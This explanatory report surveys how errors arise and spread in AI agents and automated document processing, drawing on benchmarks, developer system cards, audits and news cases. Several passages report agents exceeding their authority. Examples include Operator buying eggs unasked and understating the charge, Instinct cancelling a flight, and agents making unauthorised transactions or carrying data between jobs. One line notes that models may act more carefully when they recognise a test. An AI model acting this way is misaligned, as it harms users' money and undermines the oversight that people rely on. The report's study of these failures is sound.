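A clerk or a simple rule could catch the first three. A required field that comes back empty is easy to notice, and a misspelled name may not match any supplier on file. On the receipt with shifted prices, the OCR engine read the amounts correctly but moved them by one line. The items then add up to 151.000, which doesn't match the total of 88.000.

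A receipt's date can't be checked against a sum. On a receipt from Security & OA Trading, PaddleOCR misread 7/6/2016 as 7/0z018, which is not a valid date. Qwen, which had only this text, replaced the z with "2/2" and produced 7/02/2018, a valid date in the wrong year. Qwen returned the right date when it had the correct transcript.

This repair did more harm than leaving the date garbled. Software that accepts only valid dates would reject 7/0z018, and a clerk could then read the right date off the receipt. The same software would accept 7/02/2018, and the expense would go into the accounts for the wrong year. Anvari didn't run such a format check, but its effect on these two values is clear. A rule against future dates would help only if the company entered the receipt before 2018.

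Anvari doesn't report how often each kind of damage occurs, and all four examples come from one small model. A stronger model might leave an unreadable date blank or fill in a more convincing guess.

### Agents that act before they have checked

An agent with tools can make a similar mistake by acting on a fact that it never established. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested for this with SafeActBench, a set of 656 cases in customer service, finance, healthcare and three other areas. The cases become more demanding in stages:

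- In 86 cases, the agent only judges whether a proposed action is acceptable.
- In 175, it has to investigate and then take no action.
- In 131, it has to investigate and take one action.
- In 132, it has to take a chain of actions, and later ones may need the results of earlier ones.
- In 132, the actions have branching dependencies. Most of these cases fork, rejoin or both.

Suppose an agent has to refund a duplicate charge and notify the customer. It must look up that charge, confirm it is a duplicate, and check it qualifies for a refund. Looking up a different charge for the same amount doesn't count. If the refund returns the reference number R42, a notification that needs the number must use R42. A program checks the agent's log for each of these steps.

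The researchers ran five models, each with two versions of the software that runs the agent's working loop. The agents were good at judging actions that someone else had proposed. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, the best combination overall, got 98% of those cases right, but 60% to 66% of the cases of each other kind. The table shows where runs went wrong when each model used the software most closely associated with it.

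| Model | Single action: acted too early | Chain: missing evidence | Chain: partly completed | Branching: missing evidence | Branching: partly completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 36% | 27% | 24% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 30% | 21% | 27% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39% | 25% | 21% | 24% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37% | 24% | 27% | 31% | 29% |
| GLM-5.2 | 67% | 80% | 33% | 61% | 14% |

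The single-action figures are percentages of the runs in which the agent acted, while the other figures are percentages of all runs. One run can have both faults.

Failures often began before the first action. When an agent finished investigating before it acted, it succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations. However, an agent that acts too early may still do the right thing, such as issuing a correct refund without checking, so these figures overstate how often a customer would get a wrong result.

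In longer jobs, a missing check may go unnoticed until other actions have taken effect. In one case, Claude Opus 5 had to submit a compliance report, archive the receipt, create a deadline reminder and close the filing. The receipt and reminder depended on the submission, and closing depended on both. The agent passed on every reference number correctly, but the scoring program found no sign that it had consulted the required legal rule. The simulator rejected the final step, but the agent had already submitted the report.

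In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol changed the logging on a live system and then had to create a task to validate the change. It entered a change-request number where the system's name belonged, so the simulator rejected the task. The change stayed in place with no validation scheduled. A real system might have accepted the task if the wrong entry had matched another record.

Lin and colleagues also removed one decisive record from 43 single-action cases. The three agents they tested still acted in 47% to 54% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted, it had called the tool that should have supplied the record, so it may have noticed that the record was missing and acted anyway. Agents acted less often, in 14% to 23% of runs, when the user claimed that someone had already checked the missing record. The claim may have drawn their attention to its absence.

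### Wrong facts passed from agent to agent

Researchers can measure how an error spreads by planting one and following it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong figures in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. The first agent copied figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote the report, and the fourth checked it for consistency without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar altered the figures after the first agent had copied them.

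In one example, a company's costs were $63.1 billion but appear as $71.2 billion. The second agent calculates an increase from the wrong figure, the writer blames the increase on supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the report because it is consistent.

The errors were harder to find in the final report than just after the copying step. GPT-4o, which didn't have the right figures, flagged 72% of the errors just after copying but only 51% in the final report. A program that had the right figures found 92% just after copying and 67% in the final report. GPT-4o and the program both missed the same 24% of errors in the final report.

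Singh and Pawar then ran the chain with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without any checks, 61% of the planted figures reached the final report. Most of the rest disappeared when the writing agent turned the calculations into prose, probably because it left some numbers out. A percentage calculated from an omitted figure could still be wrong.

Checks after every step cut the share of errors that survived to 16%, while a single check at the end left it at 58%. Singh and Pawar conclude that when a check happens matters more than whether there is one. Their comparison exaggerates the effect, because the final check could only report errors, while the earlier ones also passed corrections to the next agent. Still, the check straight after copying caught 75% of the errors, and the one just before the final review caught 11%. A figure is much easier to compare with its source before another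 agent has turned it into a sentence.

An agent that has the right information can also resist a wrong fact from another agent. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026), a planner, a booking agent and a travel advisor worked on the same trip. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination, and every agent saw the others' messages. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 49 of 50 messages from the planner and advisor mentioned the wrong city only as another source's claim, and none adopted it. With Llama 3.3 70B, 2 of 40 messages adopted it.

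An earlier version of the paper reported that the error contaminated the other agents. Rodrigues withdrew that claim because the language model that scored the messages may have counted any mention of the wrong city as an error. The new result also has weaknesses, because the agents had instructions to flag discrepancies and language models assigned the labels without a human check.

The other two agents' resistance might not have saved the trip, because the booking agent buys the ticket and it usually kept the wrong destination. It named that destination as its own in 96% of its messages when it worked alone and in 80% when it could see the others' objections. Its instructions told it to repeat the wrong details, so a real agent might give way more easily.

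The way agents are connected also affects how errors spread. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in six arrangements of agents, including chains, votes and debates. They measured how much each agent's output changed when its input contained an error, and used this to predict the effect on the whole system. In simplified form, their model multiplies these measurements along each path through the system and adds the results.

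If each agent passes on 60% of an error, three agents in a row pass on 0.6^3, or 22%. If the first agent instead sends its work to two others and a final agent relies on both, the error has two paths and about 43% gets through. The full model also distinguishes several types of error. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical prediction. Giving reference documents to the agent the model identified as the weak point raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points compared with giving no documents.

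### Which errors die out and which grow

Later steps can also recover the meaning of damaged text. Researchers often study this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and a language model uses them to answer questions. An early test, *OCR Hinders RAG* (2024), used artificial OCR noise and questions that a language model had written about document pages. It concluded that OCR harms RAG, but newer studies show that the harm depends on the kind of damage.

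Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, distorted the text of nine university assignments to stop students from giving them to chatbots. They ran the pages through three OCR engines and asked ChatGPT to complete the assignments from the results. EasyOCR's character error rate on the distorted pages was 56%, yet ChatGPT's failure rate rose only from 6% to 22%. GOT-OCR2 had a lower character error rate, 48%, but ChatGPT failed 44% of the time with its text. ChatGPT always failed with text from Tesseract, which recovered nothing usable.

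Across all three engines, failures rose from 7% to 56%, so ChatGPT recovered from only some of the damage. The sample is small, and the gap between 22% and 44% is only 4 points out of a possible 18. Errors also matter less in this task than in invoice processing, because a model can write an essay from the gist of the question but can't get an account number from the gist of an invoice.

*When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of damage by running difficult business documents through ten OCR systems and having a language model answer questions from the resulting text.

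| Source of difficulty | OCR accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed fonts | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Watermarks | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Busy backgrounds | 77.4% | 88.7% |
| Tables split across pages | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Old books with unusual reading order | 42.8% | 50.2% |
| Meaning carried by formatting | 82.9% | 52.8% |

The two scores measure different things, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide. Still, the model handled watermarks well, which damage individual words but leave the rest of the sentence to infer them from. It did far worse when the meaning depended on formatting, even though OCR accuracy was slightly higher.

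One contract had a delivery deadline of 90 days and a late fee of $5,000 a day, both crossed out and replaced with 60 days and $2,000 a day. The OCR text had every word right but omitted the strikethroughs, so it read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The language model couldn't determine which terms applied and attributed the conflict to drafting errors in the contract. That response at least alerts the reader to a problem, whereas an agent that had to fill in a single deadline might enter the deleted 90 days.

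Errors tend to disappear when a later step checks the fact against a second source. The rest of a sentence can reveal a damaged word, the items on a receipt can expose a wrong total, and the original request can show that another agent has the wrong city. Errors grow when the only copy of a fact changes to a wrong but valid value and later steps calculate from it or act on it. A misspelled supplier name on an invoice is therefore less dangerous than a wrong due date, because the name also appears on the purchase order and the due date may appear nowhere else.

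## Developers' tests and official audits of systems in use

The experiments described so far used simulated companies and prepared documents. Companies that sell agents test their own products before release, and some publish figures on how customers use them. Government auditors have examined how the US tax agency turns paper returns into data. This evidence is closer to real use, but each organisation chose what to measure and had its own reasons to leave things out.

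### Thirteen errors in 100 everyday tasks

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report released with the company's early browser agent, counts the agent's mistakes on 100 tasks like those OpenAI expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The test measured how often the agent made mistakes without its safeguards.

The testers found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were partly irreversible or possibly severe:

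- The agent sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- In two cases, it wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for food delivery.

An error that is easy to reverse can do more harm than one that can't be reversed. A wrong date on a reminder takes seconds to fix, but a patient who trusts it may miss a dose before someone corrects it. A wrong food order can't be returned once it arrives, but the loss is at most the price of a meal.

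With only 100 tasks, 13 errors are consistent with a true error rate of about 8% to 21%, and five serious errors with a rate of about 2% to 11%. These ranges account only for chance variation. OpenAI picked the tasks before the product had any users, so the mix was a forecast of what users would ask for. The 13% can't be compared with the failure rates on simulated airline tasks, because an agent that gives up on a booking fails the task but may cause no nuisance.

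The same report describes a test in which Operator had to copy the first 60 letters of an Ebola virus genome from a website. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but never gave the right letters, because it misread or miscounted them. When it needed to move a password-like key or a Bitcoin address, it almost always read the characters off the screen instead of copying and pasting them. A booking reference is much shorter but equally random, so it is open to the same errors as the account numbers and part codes discussed earlier.

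### How much the confirmations helped

OpenAI then trained the agent to ask for the user's approval before actions such as purchases. It reports that these confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but doesn't explain the calculation. If the cut applied equally to every kind of error, the 13 errors per 100 tasks would fall to about 1.3, and the five serious ones to about 0.5.

In a separate test of 607 tasks, covering 20 categories of risky action, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. At that rate, confirmations can prevent at most 92% of errors, and users would have to catch about 98% of the errors in the actions they review to reach the 90% figure. If users caught 80%, as in the earlier ticket example, confirmations would prevent about 74%. The 90% figure may give extra weight to severe errors, or it may be based on a user who reads everything.

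As further safeguards, Operator refused high-risk tasks such as bank transactions and paused on email sites whenever the user stopped watching. When OpenAI offered the model to outside developers in March 2025, it recommended human oversight for work outside the browser, where it said the model was "not yet highly reliable".

### Later reports count questions, not mistakes

OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator four months after launch. Its addendum to the o3 system card (OpenAI, 2025) gave a new confirmation rate but no new result for the 100 everyday tasks. OpenAI also reported confirmation rates in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers Operator's successor, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which compares seven models. The table shows how often each agent asked for confirmation when it should have.

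| Published | Model | General confirmations | Financial transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator, based on GPT-4o | 92% | Not given separately |
| May 2025 | Operator, based on o3 | 94% | 100% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 91% | 100% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 94% | 100% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 98% |

The general rate has barely changed in 18 months. OpenAI first published rates of 92% and 94% for the two Operator models, then gave 90.8% and 92.1% in July 2025, so differences of a point or two mean little. OpenAI also noted that many of ChatGPT agent's apparent misses were scoring mistakes, so the agent's true rate was higher than 91%.

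Missed confirmations can lead to wrong purchases, as the unrequested egg purchase in the next section shows, but they may account for few of them. Suppose an agent asks for confirmation before 98% of its purchases, 5% of the purchases it plans are wrong, and the user catches 80% of the wrong ones when asked. Out of 1,000 planned purchases, one wrong purchase would go through because the agent didn't ask, and about ten would go through because the user approved them. Raising the confirmation rate to 100% would therefore help much less than making the agent more accurate or its questions clearer, neither of which the confirmation rate measures.

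The rate also does not count needless questions. An agent that asked for approval before every click would score 100%, and its users would probably soon approve everything without reading it.

OpenAI also tested whether agents overwrite other people's work. Testers changed a user's data during a task, then checked whether the agent had kept the changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 out of 1 for preserving them, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. Both scored only 0.44 for preserving the changes and also completing the task correctly. The tasks were deliberately hard, but the situation is common in offices, where a clerk may correct a supplier's address while an agent is updating the same record.

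### Purchases that nobody authorised

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to measuring errors themselves. OpenAI tested four models in realistic business software for email, web browsing, project management and sales. It designed the tasks to invite mistakes, with ambiguous instructions, similar items and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. Each model ran both with and without the written policy on when to ask for approval that users get by default.

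| Model | Unauthorised transactions, no policy | Unauthorised transactions, with policy | All unintended outcomes, no policy | All unintended outcomes, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Without the policy, each model's rate is higher for transactions than overall, presumably because the transaction rate covers only tasks in which the agent could spend money.

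The written policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths. It cut Astra's by just over a third, because Astra rarely made them even without the policy. Astra's remaining 4.3% are cases in which it committed the user's money despite having instructions on when to ask.

Sol asked for confirmation before 98% of financial transactions in the standard test, but in the harder one it made unauthorised transactions 7.4% of the time with the policy in place. A nearly perfect score on ordinary cases evidently doesn't carry over to confusing ones, and a real booking site can also be confusing, with similar fares and pre-ticked extras.

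The size of Astra's improvement depends on the comparison. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol on an internal test of the hardest business scenarios. In the table above, the reduction is 82% without the policy and just over 60% with it. The figure with the policy is closer to what a customer would experience.

Ordinary users should see lower rates than these, since the tasks were designed to provoke errors. However, OpenAI lists the models' awareness of being tested as a limitation of its results, and an agent that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would with a real credit card.

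The table also leaves out the most common worry about a booking agent. If a traveller approves a ticket to the wrong Portland, the transaction is authorised, so this test would probably not count it. For that kind of mistake, the 13 errors from January 2025 remain the more relevant result, though the model that made them is long out of date. Companies publish system cards when they release new products, and they have little commercial reason to repeat a test that mainly lists their agent's mistakes. Records of refunds and complaints would be better evidence, but publishing them could invite claims against the company.

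### Agents that keep working

Dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, run on Astra and can work through a long series of jobs. OpenAI tested them on a harder selection of the business tasks and found severe unintended outcomes in 0.84% of cases. In another test, the permissions or the scope of a job changed while the agent worked. Dots passed 45 of the 49 cases, including all 17 in which the change in permission was explicit.

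Agents did worse at keeping the limits of one job separate from those of the next. For example, a user who lets an agent charge a business trip to the company card hasn't allowed it to use that card for a family holiday. In OpenAI's test, the agent had to infer such limits from records, earlier decisions and common sense. It overstepped them in 8.6% of runs with five jobs between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the violations was severe. Typical ones were carrying information from one job to an unrelated one or editing a shared document.

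Longer chains give an agent more chances to go wrong, but that may not explain the whole increase. If each job carried the same independent risk, going from seven jobs to twelve would raise the rate from 8.6% to about 14%. The rest of the increase could be chance, or the agent may lose track of its limits as earlier jobs pile up. Giving the model a set amount of reasoning improved results on the longer chains.

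### How closely people supervise real agents

The developers' tests measure what an agent does when a user is available to respond. Anthropic has studied how often people are involved in practice. In the sample of tool calls described earlier, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval. Anthropic judged 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, but the published percentages don't show how many of those a person had approved.

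Both supervision figures are probably too high. The model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none, for instance when the human text in a log was only material for the agent to process. It also missed some human involvement, because a customer's staff may review the agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see.

People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, where approving every step takes longer.

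People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary, and it argues against rules requiring approval of every action.

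That conclusion suits programming better than travel. A programmer can test the agent's work and usually restore an earlier version. Interrupting an agent just after it has bought a non-refundable ticket is too late to prevent the purchase. Someone who delegates a booking to save time is also unlikely to watch the agent work.

None of this gives an error rate, because Anthropic examined each call in isolation, often couldn't tell whether it was real or part of a test, and, for privacy reasons, couldn't read the underlying records. It could see that an agent had reserved a table, but couldn't check whether the diner wanted that evening. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that most use is low-risk, because it sells models, although it published several caveats that weaken its figures.

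Businesses that build agents tend to let them take only a few steps on their own. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in live or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Of these systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. This limits how far errors can build up. By the earlier formula, an agent with 99% accuracy per step gets ten steps right about 90% of the time, and a person can check the result before the next ten.

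About half of the systems served the company's own employees. Teams told the researchers that they released agents internally first because mistakes there did less harm and colleagues could catch them. Even agents used by outsiders usually assisted an expert, who checked the final output.

Developers' checks are mostly informal. People did most of the evaluation for 74% of the systems, and 75% of teams used no formal benchmark, relying instead on expert feedback or on comparing versions with live users. These methods can show that a new version is better than the old one without showing how often either is wrong. Fifteen of the 20 agents discussed in the interviews could work in the background, and some processed requests in overnight batches. An agent that misreads a date format could repeat the error in hundreds of records before staff arrive in the morning.

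The newest models' scores are also a limited guide to agents in use, because some teams kept older models running after an upgrade broke an agent they had tuned to the previous model's behavior. A company may therefore still be booking travel or posting invoices with a model that no longer appears on the leaderboards.

Pan and colleagues studied successful deployments, which they found largely through their own professional networks, and companies decided whether their teams could take part. A company that had switched off its agent after a series of wrong payments would have had little reason to participate. The researchers asked about applications, design, evaluation and challenges but did not measure errors, and they are now working on direct audits of deployed systems. Their data end in November 2025, before consumer agents such as Muse and Dots reached millions of people.

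### Machine reading of paper tax returns

Official auditors have no product to sell. One of the largest form-processing projects they have examined is at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, which receives about 90 million pieces of mail a year and is paying contractors to turn the paper into data. As in the invoice example, the contractors scan the pages and extract the values, using the IRS's schema for each form. Their staff then check the values against the scans and correct any errors before the data enter the IRS's electronic filing system, from which a wrong figure could reach a taxpayer's account.

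The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, has reported on this work twice in 2026. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Achieving Paperless Processing* (2026) found that contractors had scanned 517,000 of the 9.8 million paper returns of three main types received in the 2025 filing season, or 5%. Earlier pilots had handled 3.8 million returns, and TIGTA concluded that they proved the method could work. This conclusion concerns feasibility, and a feasible system can still misread some forms.

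Quality comes up mainly in a separate project to scan old gift tax returns. The IRS chose not to extend a contract for that project, partly because of the quality of the scans. The scans were archive images, so the decision doesn't show how accurately anyone extracted data from current returns.

The contractors were handling more returns by the end of 2025. According to TIGTA's *An Assessment of the IRS's Implementation of the Zero Paper Initiative* (2026), they scanned 2.2 million of the 11.9 million returns of the same three types received from May to December, or 18%. If even 1% of the scanned returns still had a wrong value after the staff check, that would be 22,000 returns.

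Neither TIGTA report's findings include an extraction error rate. The two reports concentrated on volume, cost and readiness, and TIGTA plans to review quality later. The IRS should have relevant figures, because each contractor is guaranteed 70,000 documents a week if it can handle them, and any further work depends on measures that include timeliness, accuracy and rejected scans. The contractors have little reason to publish their mistakes before TIGTA's review, because they share contracts worth up to $2.3 billion.

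When an error rate is published, its meaning will depend on whether it was measured before or after staff check the software's work. A rate from before the check measures the software alone, while a low rate from after it could hide a heavy reliance on human correction. Cost comparisons can mislead in a similar way. TIGTA points out that the IRS's estimates for processing a paper return include the cost of fixing errors but the contractors' scanning bills do not, so comparing the two would make scanning look cheaper than it is.

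The 2026 filing season made the contractors' accuracy more important. Two of the systems the IRS uses to convert paper returns weren't ready when the season began, according to a summary by MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, of an August report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The system for individual returns couldn't process the new forms for six weeks, and the one for business returns couldn't process them at any point in the season. The IRS therefore sent about 3.7 million business returns to outside vendors, up from 443,000 the year before.

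Taxpayers noticed the delays. Individual paper returns took an average of 30 days, against a target of 13 working days, and employers' quarterly returns took 72 days, up from 25 in 2024. MeriTalk's summary does not include an error rate. Delays are far easier to audit than silent errors. An auditor can measure a delay from two dates in a database, but finding a silent error requires comparing the record with the paper field by field.

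## Reported cases of wrong bookings, purchases and records

News reports usually start with a person who has found an unexpected charge, a changed flight or a refusal letter, then trace the error back towards its cause, while audits and tests rarely follow an error to the person it affects. Some of the cases below rest on one user's post or on unnamed officials, and several omit the outcome. The systems include some that are not agents of the kind described so far, such as an airline's rebooking software, a résumé sorter and an office scanner. All of them did a narrow job, and other people relied on the result.

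### A dozen eggs for $31

In February 2025, a Washington Post reporter asked OpenAI's Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. In his article, which the NZ Herald republished, he says he had also signed in to his grocery delivery services so that Operator could search them, but hadn't thought about the credit cards saved there.

Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. The reporter said Operator could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart. There it bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, although the reporter had asked only for a search. A $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a 25-cent bag fee, a $3 tip and a $3 priority fee brought the total charge to $31.43.

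The reporter had walked away from his computer and learned of the purchase a few minutes later from his credit card app. Operator reported a total of $19.68, which was too low, probably because Instacart's checkout screen hid some of the fees. OpenAI said Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, which should have made it ask before buying anything. The reporter doesn't say whether he got a refund.

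He couldn't find out why Operator placed the order. One plausible reason is that delivery sites show the full price only at checkout, so an agent looking for the cheapest delivered eggs has to get that far, and one more click then places the order.

Operator's more serious mistake was buying anything at all, but it is also unclear whether it found the cheapest option. Meeting Mercato's minimum would have taken four dozen eggs, or $23.96 before any delivery charge, so a single dozen from Instacart may not have cost much more.

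In the same week of tests, Operator misread a price without doing any damage. The reporter asked it to find a cheaper plan from his internet provider, and it reported one for $13 a month. He was paying $68, so he checked the browser window and saw "-$13", meaning $13 less than his current plan. When he asked for the full price, Operator gave the right total and pointed out that the plan would go up by $16 after an introductory period. He would then have paid about $3 more than before. The error appeared only in the chat, where he had time to question it, whereas he learned of the egg order only after it had gone through.

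### Three complaints about Instinct

Instinct is a personal assistant from the startup Spear Street Technology. Users text, call or email it, and it operates websites for them with the accounts and cards they connect. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) collects three second-hand complaints about it. Two come from users' posts on X and the third from a Business Insider article, so each seems to rest on one person's experience.

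In one case, a user asked Instinct for a flight's cancellation terms, and it cancelled the flight before showing what that would cost. Direct Message News doesn't report when the user noticed, how much the ticket had cost or whether the airline reinstated it. If the fare was refundable and seats remained, the user may have lost only the difference between the old fare and the new one. The user may have lost the whole fare if it was non-refundable.

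The error has at least two possible causes. Instinct may have misread a question about cancelling as an instruction to cancel. Or it may have understood the question and started the cancellation process because the website showed the terms there. A model that understands requests better would prevent the first mistake, but not necessarily the second, in which the agent misjudges what a button will do.

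In another case, Instinct booked a restaurant table that a man in Los Angeles hadn't authorised, and he had to pay $200. The article doesn't say what he had asked the assistant to do or whether he got a refund. It calls the charge a cancellation fee, but its headline calls it a no-show fee. It is therefore unclear whether somebody noticed the booking before the meal, but too late to cancel for free, or the restaurant held the table for a guest who may not have known about it.

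The remaining complaint concerns Resy, a restaurant booking service, which temporarily suspended a user's account after Instinct repeatedly tried to get a reservation. The problem was the number of attempts, since software can keep trying for as long as its instructions allow, long after a person would have given up or tried another evening. The user presumably found out when the account stopped working.

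Resy has commercial reasons to be strict. It tells restaurants that it monitors for misuse and deactivates accounts that break its terms, and that bots and brokers fail to show up four times as often as other customers. That figure includes people who reserve tables to resell them, so it is weak evidence about personal assistants. But Resy may not be able to tell an assistant that keeps retrying from a reseller's bot. Some companies ban agents altogether, as United has done for flight bookings. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) discusses United's ban for travellers looking for lower fares.

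Three complaints can't support Direct Message News's conclusion that such failures "are not edge cases". The article's summary also exaggerates the problems. It refers to cancelled flights and users banned from platforms, but the text describes one cancelled flight and one temporary suspension.

### American Airlines' automatic rebookings

American Airlines' Automated ReAccommodation software (AURA) predicts which passengers will miss a connection and moves them to another flight before they miss it, without a request from them (Elliott, 2026, *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?*). American says it introduced the system in 2023.

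In August 2026, AURA rebooked Marc Thiessen, a Washington Post columnist, and Beverly Hallberg, a media consultant, because it predicted that they would miss their connecting flights. Their incoming flights were late, but the connecting flights were late too. AURA entered the new flights in the airline's reservation system, so the passengers lost their original seats.

Both noticed the same day. Thiessen complained on X, and Hallberg replied that she had phoned the airline while stuck on the tarmac to get her original booking restored. She got her seat back. Elliott says that Thiessen kept flying, but not whether he got his seat back. Elliott mentions no financial loss for either of them and concludes that the airline owed them no compensation.

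American says the technology has cut the average delay to customers' final destinations by 25% since 2023. The complaints are compatible with that claim, because the best policy for the average passenger will sometimes be wrong for an individual. Suppose rebooking saves three hours for someone who would have missed the connection and costs two hours for someone who would have caught it. If p is the chance of a missed connection, rebooking reduces the expected delay when:

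3 × p > 2 × (1 − p)

This holds whenever p is above 40%. Software that minimises average delay would therefore rebook a passenger with a 45% chance of missing the connection, even though she would probably catch it. Out of 100 such passengers, 45 would save a total of 135 hours and 55 would lose a total of 110. The average delay would fall, but most of the rebooked passengers would have reason to complain.

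A wrong prediction may also have been reasonable at the time, for example if the connecting flight's delay appeared only after AURA had acted. The software should then be judged on whether it checks again and gives the passenger the original seat back. That may become impossible after a while, because one purpose of early rebooking is to free seats for other passengers.

The 25% figure deserves some caution because it comes from the airline, and because delays also depend on weather, schedules and staffing, which changed over the same three years. Elliott doesn't report how American separated the software's effect from theirs. The measure also leaves out some of the harm from a wrong guess, such as the time Hallberg spent on the phone. But two public complaints are much weaker evidence than this figure of how well the system works overall, and experienced travellers who replied to Thiessen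 defended it.

### Scanners that changed the numbers

One of the best-known errors in document processing is older than today's AI agents. In the summer of 2013, the German computer scientist David Kriesel investigated a building plan scanned on a Xerox office machine. The original plan listed the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the scan showed 14.13 for all three.

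The cause was file compression. The machine divided the page into small patches, stored only one of any that looked alike, and reused it wherever a similar patch had appeared. When two numbers in small print looked similar enough, one replaced the other. No OCR was involved, so the image was wrong before any software read it.

The wrong numbers went into ordinary scanned files, from which they could pass into archives, invoices and engineering records. The digits were perfectly sharp, without the blur that usually alerts readers to a bad photocopy. The error on the building plan was discovered because the area printed for a large room was too small for its size on the drawing. A reader would have had no similar way to spot a wrong digit in a list of account numbers.

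Xerox at first attributed the problem to a low-quality setting that carried a warning about substituted characters. Kriesel then showed that it also occurred at other settings, and Xerox released a software fix. He estimated that affected machines had been in use for about eight years, and nobody knows the total cost of the errors. The fix could not repair existing files, and an office that had shredded its paper originals had nothing to compare them with.

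The case is still relevant because many form-processing agents work from scans. If the scan shows a wrong value, an agent can read it perfectly and still enter the wrong value, and a clerk who checks the entry against the scan will approve it.

### An AI tool that took "officer" to mean police experience

In autumn 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was hiring quickly under a mandate to take on 10,000 recruits by the end of the year, according to Gizmodo's *AI Tool Reportedly Sent ICE Recruits Into the Field Without Proper Training*. The agency used an AI tool to find applicants who had already worked as law enforcement officers, who needed only four weeks of online training. Other recruits had to take an eight-week course at a federal training centre in Georgia, which covered subjects such as immigration law and handling guns.

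The tool put everyone whose résumé contained the word "officer" into the experienced group, including compliance officers and applicants who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers. The word did appear in their résumés, but the tool got its meaning wrong, as when an agent enters a subtotal as the total. The grouping determined which training programme a recruit entered, and some recruits went to field offices after the shorter one.

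The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* reports that ICE found the mistake itself, began reviewing new hires' résumés by hand and recalled recruits to the training centre. Field offices also give recruits further training before they go out on the street, and the affected recruits probably received it. The officials who described the case didn't know how many recruits had been wrongly placed or how many of them had started making arrests.

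Both articles draw on an NBC News report that cited two unnamed officials. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, did not immediately respond to The Independent. Neither article names the tool, but it behaved more like a keyword search than a current language model, which would normally know that a compliance officer isn't a police officer. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well new models read résumés, but better evidence of how a single misinterpretation can affect a large share of the records in a batch.

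Most new applicants ended up in the experienced group, a sign that something was wrong. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants have police experience, and all 300 use the word "officer", as do half of the other 700. The tool would then select 650 people, of whom 350 (54%) have no police experience. Reading five of the selected résumés at random would give about a 98% chance of finding at least one mistake. The same check would almost certainly miss an error that affects one record in a thousand.

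The recruits had little reason to report the error, since it put them in a shorter online course. If the tool had sent experienced police officers to Georgia for eight weeks, some would probably have complained within days.

### Job duties that an applicant never had

Kémy Adé, a French health scientist, was a postdoctoral researcher at McMaster University when she applied for permanent residence in Canada. In February 2026, the immigration department refused her application on the grounds that her job duties didn't match the Canadian work experience she was claiming. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), a column by a Canadian lawyer, retells the case from the Toronto Star's report.

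According to the letter, Adé wired control circuits, built panels for robots and other controls, and did programming and troubleshooting. She had never done this work or mentioned it in her application. The false description became part of the reasons for an official decision on her application for permanent residence.

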